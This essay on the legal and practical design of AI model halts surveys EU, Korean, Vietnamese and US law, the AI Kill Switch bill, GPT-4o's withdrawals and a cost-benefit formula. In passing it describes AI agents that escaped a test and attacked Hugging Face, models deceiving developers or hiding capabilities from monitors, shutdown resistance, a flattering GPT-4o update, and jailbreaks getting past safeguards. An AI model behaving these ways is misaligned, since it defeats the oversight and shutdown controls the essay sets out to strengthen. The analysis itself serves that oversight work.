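Perez also examined forty AI laws, technical standards and voluntary frameworks. Only seven contain a binding stop requirement: the EU's AI Act, two Korean laws, two Chinese measures, and one law each from Vietnam and California. These may let officials order a halt, require a company to carry one out, or require a built-in ability to stop.

The low total partly reflects how Perez counts. Thirteen of the 40 are similar American state laws on companion chatbots, and counting them as one gives seven out of 28. Some of the others are companies' own frameworks, which could not contain a binding legal rule.

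The gaps in the seven laws are more worrying than their number. Only the EU, Vietnamese and older Korean laws provide for stopping a system while it is running. None fully specifies how different companies should coordinate a stop, what records they must keep, or when the system may restart. California's rule is very narrow. It requires a provider to revoke a licence within 96 hours if the licensee modifies the system so that it can no longer label its output as AI-generated.

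Other laws give officials information but no power to act on it. California requires developers to report serious incidents, including some in which a model deceives its developer to escape control, and New York will do so from January 2027. If an incident puts lives in immediate danger, the developer must report it to an authority within 24 hours, but neither law specifies what that authority should do next.

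### The EU's powers and when they apply

The AI Act spreads the power to stop a system among several parties:

| Measure | Who acts | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Press a stop button on a high-risk system (Article 14) | The person overseeing it | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Disable, withdraw or recall a high-risk system that breaks the rules (Article 20) | Its provider | December 2027 or August 2028 |
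| Suspend use of a high-risk system that appears dangerous (Article 26) | The organisation using it | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Order a provider to correct, withdraw or recall a system (Article 79) | A national authority | August 2026 |
| Require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model (Article 93) | The European Commission | August 2026 |

In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act shortly before most duties for high-risk systems were due to begin. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), these duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems used in areas such as hiring, education and policing, and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into regulated products, such as medical devices. The stop button that discussions of the AI Act often mention is one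 of these duties, so the law does not yet require it.

The official powers kept their original date of 2 August 2026, but national authorities can do little with them yet. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) notes that enforcement can begin only where a country has set up its authority. Article 79 is also of limited use for now because it covers systems that break the AI Act's rules, and most of the rules for high-risk systems do not apply yet. Even when they do, an authority can give the provider up to 15 working days to act, which is slightly longer than Fable 5's entire suspension.

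The Commission's power over general-purpose models is much stronger. The July amendments did not postpone the obligations of these models' developers (Steptoe, *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, 2026). A developer that refuses to withdraw a model can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission therefore has a clearer legal basis for removing a model like Fable 5 from the EU market than the American government had for its action in June.

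### Emergency shutdown in Korea and Vietnam

South Korea has the most direct emergency power. Under a 2020 law, the head of any central government agency can ask a developer, provider or user of AI to activate an "emergency shutdown" if people's lives or bodies are in imminent danger. The recipient must comply unless they have a good reason not to.

This trigger is better than one that depends on a breach of the rules, because a system can be dangerous without breaking any. But the science minister can only recommend that companies build a shutdown function, so an agency may order a company to use one it never built. No single agency is in charge. A second Korean law, in force since January 2026, lets the science minister order a company to stop violating its safety duties, but only after an investigation.

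Vietnam's law, in force since March 2026, assigns responsibilities more clearly. After a serious incident, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall the system and notify the authorities. The authorities can also order a suspension or recall. Perez's account of the Korean and Vietnamese laws covers the period up to early October 2026 and describes no use of these powers against a running system.

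### The American order and the Kill Switch bill

President Trump signed Executive Order 14,409 about a week before the June directive. It directs officials to design a voluntary system in which developers give the government access to advanced models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The section creating this system does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", so it gave the Commerce Department no basis for halting Fable 5. In September the president and six AI companies signed an accord on safety controls and audits, but it is also voluntary and does not mention stopping an AI system.

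The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill before the U.S. Congress, would create a power to stop AI systems. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026. It would apply to companies that offer others an AI system that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop and earned them at least $500 million in the previous year. These companies would have to be able to cut off individual users, stop the model from producing output, and shut the whole system down.

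The secretary of homeland security could order any of these steps after one of four kinds of incident:

- The system interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It hides a capability or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.
- It behaves in an unintended way that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in damage.

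The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) presents the bill as a response to the Fable order and the attack on Hugging Face. The bill probably would not have authorised an order in either case. The secretary can act only after one of four kinds of incident, and none was publicly known to have occurred before the Fable order. The bill also excludes incidents in structured testing. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face attack began in such a test and used a model that OpenAI had not released. Lawyers could argue that the test ended when the agents escaped, but the bill would still apply only to systems that a company offers to others.

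In other respects, the bill is better designed than the June directive. An order must be proportionate to the incident. The company must preserve the model and its records, warn users and confirm that it has complied, and the government must then check that it has. A company has 48 hours to ask for reconsideration and gets an answer within five days, although the order stays in force meanwhile. But the order has no condition for restarting the system and, unlike an SEC trading suspension, no expiry date.

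The maximum fine for defying an order is $20 million a day. For a company that earns $500 million a year from the system, each day's fine equals about 15 days' revenue. For one that earns $50 billion, it equals less than four hours' revenue, so the largest developers could afford to keep a system running while they fought the order in court.

In late November 2026 the bill was still with the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected to their fourth-highest post, wanted Congress to pass it before new members take office in January.

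### Pressure without a stop law

A government can also restrict a model by asking its developer to limit access. On 24 June 2026, while Fable 5 was still offline, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government wanted the company to release GPT-5.6 first to a short list of trusted partners. Officials would be "approving access customer by customer", according to *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026). The request came out of talks with the White House's cybersecurity and science policy offices. OpenAI complied under protest and released the model to the public about two weeks later.

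Delaying a release disrupts users less than withdrawing a model, because nobody has yet built their work around it. But OpenAI complied under voluntary agreements, so it had no statutory deadline to rely on and no formal way to appeal if officials rejected a customer. A limit on customers also doesn't affect what a company does with its own models, and the attack on Hugging Face came from inside OpenAI.

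The Pentagon pressured Anthropic by designating it a supply-chain risk, a label meant to keep a supplier's products out of defence work. Anthropic had sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused to accept any restrictions. Unlike the June directive, which stopped a model for having too few limits, the designation punished a developer for wanting more. In *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*, Froman calls both tools "ad hoc legal contortions" that the government will keep using until Congress passes a proper law.

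The courts have disagreed about the designation. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reported that the appeals court's ruling still stood in mid-November.

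The appeals court's majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. That reasoning conflicts with the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers to keep this kind of control. A military customer has good reason to fear that a supplier could switch off a model during an operation. But if it buys only models that the supplier can't switch off, someone else must be able to stop them, and the contract should specify who.

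### OpenAI withdraws GPT-4o

In Perez's data, stops most often result from private decisions, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind do not explain in their safety frameworks when they would halt a model that is already running. The frameworks mainly cover delaying development or release. In practice, developers decide case by case, and OpenAI's two withdrawals involving GPT-4o went very differently.

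On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users and endorsed their bad ideas. OpenAI began restoring the previous version on 28 April, which took about a day. According to OpenAI, its automated tests and small user trials had looked good, and it released the update even though a few expert testers had said the model felt slightly off. This is an example of Perez's fourth question, because OpenAI gave the testers' impressions too little weight until users made the same complaint.

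The rollback was easy because OpenAI had a good substitute. Users went back to a version they had used days earlier, so they lost very little, and that version did less of the harm OpenAI wanted to stop.

The second withdrawal met much more resistance. On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without warning. Many users protested, and some said they had lost a friend. The next day Altman promised to restore GPT-4o for paying subscribers, and it returned within days. He later said that OpenAI would give plenty of notice before removing it again.

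OpenAI had removed GPT-4o to simplify its product, so it had little reason to keep the model offline when users protested. It might have resisted the same protests if the model had been dangerous. But if the danger is that people become too attached to a chatbot, the users most at risk will probably protest the loudest. A company that treats complaints as a sign that it was wrong to withdraw the model could then restore it to the people it harms most.

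OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT again on 13 February 2026, this time with about two weeks' notice. Some users protested, but the company did not reverse its decision. It said only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. That figure understates demand because free users could no longer select the model. However, most people had also had six months to get used to its successors.

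## What the cases have in common, and how to design an AI halt

This table sets out the cases from finance and AI. A dash means that nobody has published a measurement.

| Case | Target | Notice | Coverage | Displacement | Evasion | Measured change in harm | End or reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US short-selling ban, 2008 | Bets against financial shares | None | High for large companies | Small, to one index fund | Little sign | No support for share prices | Expired after 14 trading days |
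| European short-selling bans, 2011 | Bets against financial shares | Little or none | Four countries | Some, to other Spanish shares | – | Studies disagree on bank risk | Lapsed (Spain, 2012) |
| South Korean short-selling ban, 2023 | Bets against all shares | Little or none | Whole market | – | – | Volatility rose | Ended after 16 months |
| China's circuit breaker, 2016 | All share trading | Public trigger | Whole market | Selling came earlier | – | Probably faster falls | Suspended after four days |
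| US circuit breaker, 2020 | All share trading | Public trigger | Nearly whole market | Brief, to futures | – | Benefit unproven | Ended by rule after 15 minutes |
| US money fund gates, 2016–2023 | Withdrawals in a crisis | Public trigger | No fund used one | Withdrawals came earlier | – | Investors fled funds near the trigger | Abolished |
| US market access rule, 2011 | Unchecked orders | About a year | All brokers | – | Weak controls at some firms | Trading costs fell about 6% | In force |
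| Australian CFD limits, 2021 | High leverage | Five months | Licensed sellers' retail clients | Wholesale status, offshore sellers | Over half of sellers | Retail net losses fell 80–91% | Extended to 2027 |
| China's crypto bans, 2017–2021 | Exchanges, then mining and all services | Weeks or less | Exchanges and most mines | Abroad, peer-to-peer | Large and lasting | World mining soon recovered | In force |
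| Indian and Nigerian bank orders, 2018 and 2021 | Banking for crypto firms | Up to three months | Banks | Peer-to-peer | – | – | Struck down; lifted |
| Tornado Cash sanctions, 2022 | A crypto mixer | None | Services around the software | Other mixers | About a quarter of use | Illicit deposits fell 77%; total laundering unknown | Lifted in 2025 |
| Italy's ChatGPT order, 2023 | One chatbot | None | Users in Italy | Copilot, Bing | Some, by VPN | – | Lifted on conditions after four weeks |
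| South Korea's DeepSeek suspension, 2025 | New downloads | Little or none | New app users | Website stayed open | – | One harmful data transfer stopped | Lifted after ten weeks |
| GPT-4o rollback, 2025 | A flattering update | None | All users | Previous version | None | – | Not reversed |
| Grok blocks, 2026 | One chatbot | Some, in Malaysia | Indonesia and Malaysia | – | – | Small change in tests elsewhere | Lifted after 12 and 22 days |
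| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 halt, 2026 | Two models | 90 minutes | All users | Mostly a weaker Claude model | Close to zero | – | Lifted after 19 days |

### Regularities and exceptions

The two best-measured improvements, in Australian clients' losses and American trading costs, followed months of notice, and in both cases the product stayed in use. This doesn't prove that notice reduces harm. The regulators could wait because the harm was steady, and steady harm is also easier to measure than harm from a crisis.

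Evasion was lowest where one company could refuse service. But users who can't evade a halt can often switch to a substitute, so low evasion is weak evidence that the halt reduced harm. For example, hardly anyone kept using Fable 5 during its suspension, but other models could do what had alarmed the government.

The 2008 ban on short selling is an exception to the pattern of displacement. Few short sellers switched to options, which had become expensive. An authority therefore needs to know both whether a substitute exists and how much it costs.

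The share of users a ban covers can also be a misleading sign of whether it works. South Korea's measure against DeepSeek applied only to new users, but it worked as pressure on the developer. The Indian, Nigerian and Tornado Cash orders lasted for years and ended in retreat, and none of them came with a published condition for lifting it.

### Testing the substitutes first

An authority should normally halt a model only if the model gives people a dangerous capability that they can't easily get elsewhere. Testers can check this by giving the same harmful tasks to the suspect model and to the best alternatives, then comparing the results.

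That difference can change within months. In July 2026, British and American government testers tried Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, on 41 recent flaws in part of a web browser. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, it never managed to run any code the attacker chose, the most serious outcome, while the most capable closed models did so on an average of 20 flaws. In November Moonshot released the weights of a successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which performed about as well as Mythos 5 on three simulated networks, according to *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute. The two tests differ, so they don't measure the improvement exactly, but a comparison from July would have been a poor basis for a halt in November.

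Safeguards matter as well as capability. The July testers had switched off the closed models' outer safeguards, which an ordinary attacker would still face. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports tests done for Anthropic on an open-weight model from Z.ai. Simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, but failed against Claude models with safeguards. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but if the result is right, r in the bookkeeping formula could be above 1. Halting a well-guarded model would then push attackers towards one that refuses less and leaves no records with its developer.

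Comparative testing takes skilled people and time, which an emergency may not allow. Governments could reduce the delay by running a standard set of tests at every major release. A harder problem is that the people who would do harm may be unable to use a substitute even if one exists. Kimi K3, for example, has 2.8 trillion parameters, far too many to run on a home computer. Testers should therefore measure what novices, not just experts, can achieve with each model.

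### Stopping as little as possible

O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment Corrections*, set out an early toolkit for developers who discover a danger after release. From the mildest measures to the most drastic, a developer can:

- block particular users, or allow only approved ones
- limit how much people can use the model
- filter its answers or remove a capability
- forbid certain uses
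- shut the model down

In one invented scenario, a company raises its hourly limit on requests, and people then use its model to run agents that try to destabilise a small country. The company restores the old limit for everyone except approved customers such as emergency services. Ordinary users can still use the model but can't run large numbers of agents on it.

Some stops can be smaller still. Perez describes a California bill, never enacted, that would have made a companion chatbot pause a single conversation after a user's second credible sign of crisis within 72 hours. The conversation would have stayed paused until a human moderator had reviewed what the user said. In August 2026, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra, a model it was developing, had reached a critical level of hacking ability. It paused the internal work that did not meet stronger security rules and continued the rest.

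A narrow block is easier to evade, because users can disguise a forbidden request as a permitted one. It also requires staff to know what is wrong, and searching for the fault while the system runs can be very expensive, as it was at Knight Capital. A developer could set a time limit for finding the cause, after which staff must widen the block. The limit might be seconds for an agent that makes payments and a few hours for a newly reported jailbreak.

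### One provider or all of them

The bookkeeping formula shows why a narrow block works better when comparable providers act together. In this example, which uses invented numbers, misuse does 100 units of harm a day (H = 100). The results leave out lasting costs.

| Design | c | e | d | r | B | Net benefit per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withdraw one firm's whole model | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 60 | −35.3 |
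| Block one function at that firm | 0.8 | 0.15 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 5 | +12.6 |
| Block the function at all comparable providers | 0.8 | 0.15 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 15 | +36.2 |

For the whole model, the calculation is

100 × 0.95 × (1 − 0.02 − 0.8 × 0.9) − 60 = 24.7 − 60 = −35.3

Withdrawing the model has the highest coverage and the least evasion, but most misuse moves to a similar product, and legitimate users lose 60 units a day. Blocking one function prevents less harm, 17.6 units, but legitimate users lose only 5 units a day. When every comparable provider blocks the function, people who switch have to use much weaker tools, and the harm prevented rises to 51.2 units.

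Of the two narrow blocks, the joint block gains more than the block at one firm only if r is below about 0.72. If a good open-weight model remains available and r stays at 0.9, the joint block gains only 2.6 a day, less than the block at one firm. Joint action is also unnecessary if one firm is far ahead of the others. If r were 0.3 when that firm acted alone, its block would gain 46.2 a day, and other providers would only add to the losses by joining in.

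O'Brien and colleagues point out that a company that acts alone may lose customers to less cautious rivals. Joint action reduces this risk, but companies that agree among themselves to withdraw a service could break competition law, so a public authority should make the request. The companies also have to agree before the emergency. In September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed coordinated checkpoints for increasingly capable models, and the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the idea the same day, according to Perez. His proposal was about the pace of development, but the same companies could agree on a procedure for stopping a function they all offer.

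Foreign providers may refuse to comply, as DeepSeek did when Italy's regulator claimed authority over it. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) warns that people tend to use gaps between countries' rules to get round controls. Before asking domestic companies to stop, an authority should therefore estimate r for the best model that will remain available from abroad.

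### Access for defenders and critical users

A halt should leave the model available to people who use it to prevent the harm that prompted the halt. Fasano and colleagues report that organisations with early access to Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier restricted model, found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. A halt that stops such work can increase the danger if attackers use other tools.

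The developer and the government need to approve these users before an emergency. The SEC's hurried list of banks in 2008 left out obvious companies, and a hurried list of hospitals or power companies could have similar gaps. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that governments negotiate guarantees of access with the countries that produce the most capable models. Such guarantees would have helped allied users in June 2026.

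Attackers could also break into approved customers' accounts. For this reason, the company in another scenario by O'Brien and colleagues decides against keeping its model open to those customers and withdraws it from everyone. Exempt users should therefore have stronger login checks and closer monitoring, and the company should be able to cut off each one separately.

Some critical users will lose access anyway, so they need another way to work. *SoK* (2026), a review of AI security in critical infrastructure, says plans for AI incidents should include a reduced or manual service. A hospital might return to an older model for paperwork and to human staff for decisions about patients. Keeping staff who can do this costs money every year, even if there is no halt.

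### Building and rehearsing the stop

Plans for stopping AI have become more detailed since 2023, but there is little public evidence of how well they work. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) says existing incident response plans do not fit the risks of advanced AI. It calls for exercises, tools that restore an earlier safe version, and separate instructions for developers, the businesses that deploy their models, and regulators.

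*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) recommends regular simulations and a list of outside experts the company has already vetted. After an incident, reviewers should look for causes without assigning blame, so the people closest to it have less reason to hide mistakes.

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) requires that the people and systems overseeing an AI be able to notice a problem and intervene faster than the AI can act, and that developers avoid any dependency that would prevent a shutdown. If the system that authorises a shutdown itself runs on the faulty model, for example, staff would need another method, such as cutting the network connection or cancelling the agent's passwords. Plans should also account for agents that resist being stopped.

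It is easier to find promises to prepare for an emergency than evidence that the preparations work. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave Anthropic's incident procedures a score of 50%, partly because the company had said it "will develop" them. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) assesses whether countries have an emergency plan that covers AI and have held an exercise with an AI scenario since 2024. These criteria are a reasonable minimum, but a country could meet them even if its exercise went badly.

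Regulators would learn more by measuring how long a stop takes. Microsoft's internal standard, which Perez examined, calls for developers to record how long it takes to restore an earlier version everywhere a system runs. A regulator could ask large providers for the same figure and check it with an unannounced drill on a small share of traffic.

A fast stop can be misused. An attacker might trigger it to disable a hospital's software, or an official might use it against a company for political reasons. To limit this risk, a developer could let one employee block a single function but require two senior people to shut down a whole model. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) similarly distinguishes accidents, such as agents interacting too fast for people to follow, which suit automatic circuit breakers, from cases where an AI works against its operators, which need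 deliberate action in authorised steps of increasing severity.

### Which parts of the trigger to publish

Publishing the exact trigger for a halt could cause a rush like those at money market funds and on China's stock exchanges. Users who fear a halt can't stockpile access to a hosted model, but they can save its answers. An attacker might spend the last hours before an expected halt using the model to find as many software vulnerabilities as possible.

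A public trigger also lets people cause a halt on purpose. If a model had to go offline whenever someone published a certain kind of jailbreak, a competitor or a hostile government could publish one. This is less of a problem for stock exchanges, because pushing down a whole index is very expensive.

If the trigger for a halt is secret, developers can't prepare for it, and officials can apply it differently to companies they dislike. A reasonable compromise is to publish who may order a halt, what kind of evidence they need and how much more dangerous a model must be than its substitutes. Testers would keep the exact test tasks secret, as examiners do with exam questions. An independent reviewer should be able to see those tasks and check that officials used the same ones for every company.

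Publishing the general rule would still lead some people to use the model more before a halt they expect. This rush should be smaller than the rush to withdraw from a gated fund, because one person's use of a model does not usually put the next person's access at risk. If a provider sees an unusual surge in hacking requests, it can limit their rate before a halt begins.

### Expiry, restart and review

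The emergency order should expire automatically after about three weeks unless the authority renews it and publishes its reasons. This would be long enough for many software fixes, since Anthropic had its new classifier ready within 18 days. ESMA found three months too short to judge the effects of its CFD limits, but clients could keep trading under those limits. Halting a whole model can cost users much more per day, so the authority should have to justify the halt sooner.

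An expiry date can also end a halt while the danger continues. Gruetzemacher warns that relaxing containment before removing the threat restores the earlier situation. A developer might even delay a fix and wait for the order to lapse. The authority could renew the order, but it would have to show that the danger was still there.

The order should therefore state what the developer must do to bring the model back before the expiry date. Where possible, the condition should require a result, not just a new feature like the age check Italy required of ChatGPT. If the order targets a dangerous capability, outside testers could spend 200 hours trying to extract it, and the model would return if they got no more from it than from the best available substitute. Requiring a model that nobody can ever jailbreak would amount to a permanent ban, since Anthropic thinks complete resistance is probably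 impossible.

Access can return in stages, as it did in June 2026. Each stage would provide evidence about whether to continue. If harmful requests rise when the first users return, the authority can pause before restoring access to more people.

Courts took 23 months to strike down India's bank order and longer to rule against the sanctions on Tornado Cash. That is far too slow for a model that may be out of date in six months. A small standing panel of judges and technical experts could review an order within five days while the halt stays in force. Perez proposes giving supervisors and independent evaluators an enforceable right to the evidence, and the panel would need the same right against both the developer and the government.

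Such a panel would be expensive given that it might meet only twice a year. It would also be hard to find experts who understand the newest models but have no ties to the companies that make them. Members could declare their ties and stand aside from cases involving a former employer or its main competitors. Even with imperfect experts, a panel would be better than having a government department review its own order.

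### How much time a halt can buy

Nobody can recall downloaded copies of an open-weight model, so halting a closed model helps only until people can download an equivalent. The halt gains at most the lag between the two models' releases, minus the time the closed model has already been public. If the lag is five months, a halt in the first week could gain almost five months, while a halt in the fifth month could gain at most a month.

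Estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones depend on what researchers measure. On the index of general ability used in Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights were released on 4 November 2026, matched a closed model released 64 days earlier. Several other major open-weight releases had trailed by roughly two to six months. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the lag on long tasks at about 4.4 months, and Epoch AI, a research group, found an average lag of four months in general ability between January and May 2026.

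The lag in hacking ability seems longer. Barry estimated it at six to seven months for GLM-5.3 in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. In December, AISI said the gap had broadly held. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which was 64 days behind on Raschka's index, matched Mythos 5 on AISI's networks almost five months after Mythos 5 came out. Part of the difference is that Raschka compared Kimi K3.1 Pro only with models open to the public, which excluded Mythos 5.

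Public tests may also understate how far open-weight models are behind closed ones, because developers can prepare for these tests. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 tests and found a gap of four to six months on the public ones and eight to ten months on the private ones. An authority should use private tests of the specific danger if it has them.

The June 2026 halt could have gained at most about 145 days, the time from the order on 12 June to the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights. That assumes no earlier open-weight model would have served attackers equally well. The actual halt lasted 19 days. Defenders could have used a longer halt to repair software, but only if they had kept access to the models that find the flaws.

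Finding a flaw protects users only once they have installed the fix. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an experiment in which GLM-5.3 studied Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. It turned them into working attacks on six releases for roughly $1,000 each. During a halt, software companies should therefore shorten the time between publishing a fix and delivering it. Otherwise the extra months may give attackers more flaws to exploit.

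If the dangerous model is open-weight, an authority can still ask websites to stop distributing it and cloud companies to stop running it. This would affect casual users, much as the loss of Tornado Cash's website did, but not people who already have a copy. Perez found no rule in the 40 laws, standards and frameworks directed at websites where people download models. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the White House's voluntary reviews don't cover open-weight models either.

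Removing open-weight models would also hurt defenders. Hugging Face used one to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents attacked it in July 2026, according to The Next Web. Businesses also value these models because no supplier or government can suddenly take them away. Each abrupt halt of a closed model gives customers another reason to switch to one that nobody can stop. This switching is part of K, the lasting cost, and it makes the next halt less effective.

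### When to stop everything at once

Much of this design assumes that officials have time to run tests and can correct a mistake. If the possible harm is irreversible, waiting for good evidence may be a worse mistake than acting without it. Gruetzemacher argues that in the most extreme cases, governments should be ready to shut down power or other critical infrastructure to stop an AI system, even if the shutdown causes catastrophic damage.

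The formula can include rare disasters if H is an average. Suppose there is a 1% chance each day of a disaster that does 100,000 units of harm, so H is 1,000. With the other numbers unchanged, withdrawing one firm's whole model gains 187 a day, and blocking one function at that firm gains 171. If officials don't know which function is dangerous and the narrow block covers only 30% of the harm, it gains 61. Withdrawing the whole model is worthwhile if the daily chance of disaster is above about 1 in 400.

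A broad halt is more useful against a malfunction than against misuse, because a criminal who loses one model can look for another, while a fault in one company's agents does not usually move to a competitor when those agents stop. If d is zero, withdrawing the whole model gains 33.1 a day even at the original H of 100. In that case, a company whose agents are attacking other computers should stop all of them before looking for the cause.

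This reasoning is dangerous because anyone can imagine a disaster large enough to justify a halt. Officials should therefore have to explain how the disaster could happen, why this model makes it more likely, and why a narrower measure would not be enough. They could do this in a page or two on the day of the order and give the evidence to the review panel within 48 hours.

Poor evidence is a reason for a shorter first halt. Officials might stop a model for three days while the developer searches its records for attacks and outside testers compare it with other models. If the testers find a dangerous capability that people can't get elsewhere, the authority can extend the halt to three weeks. If they find nothing unusual, the model can return before most businesses have had to replace it.
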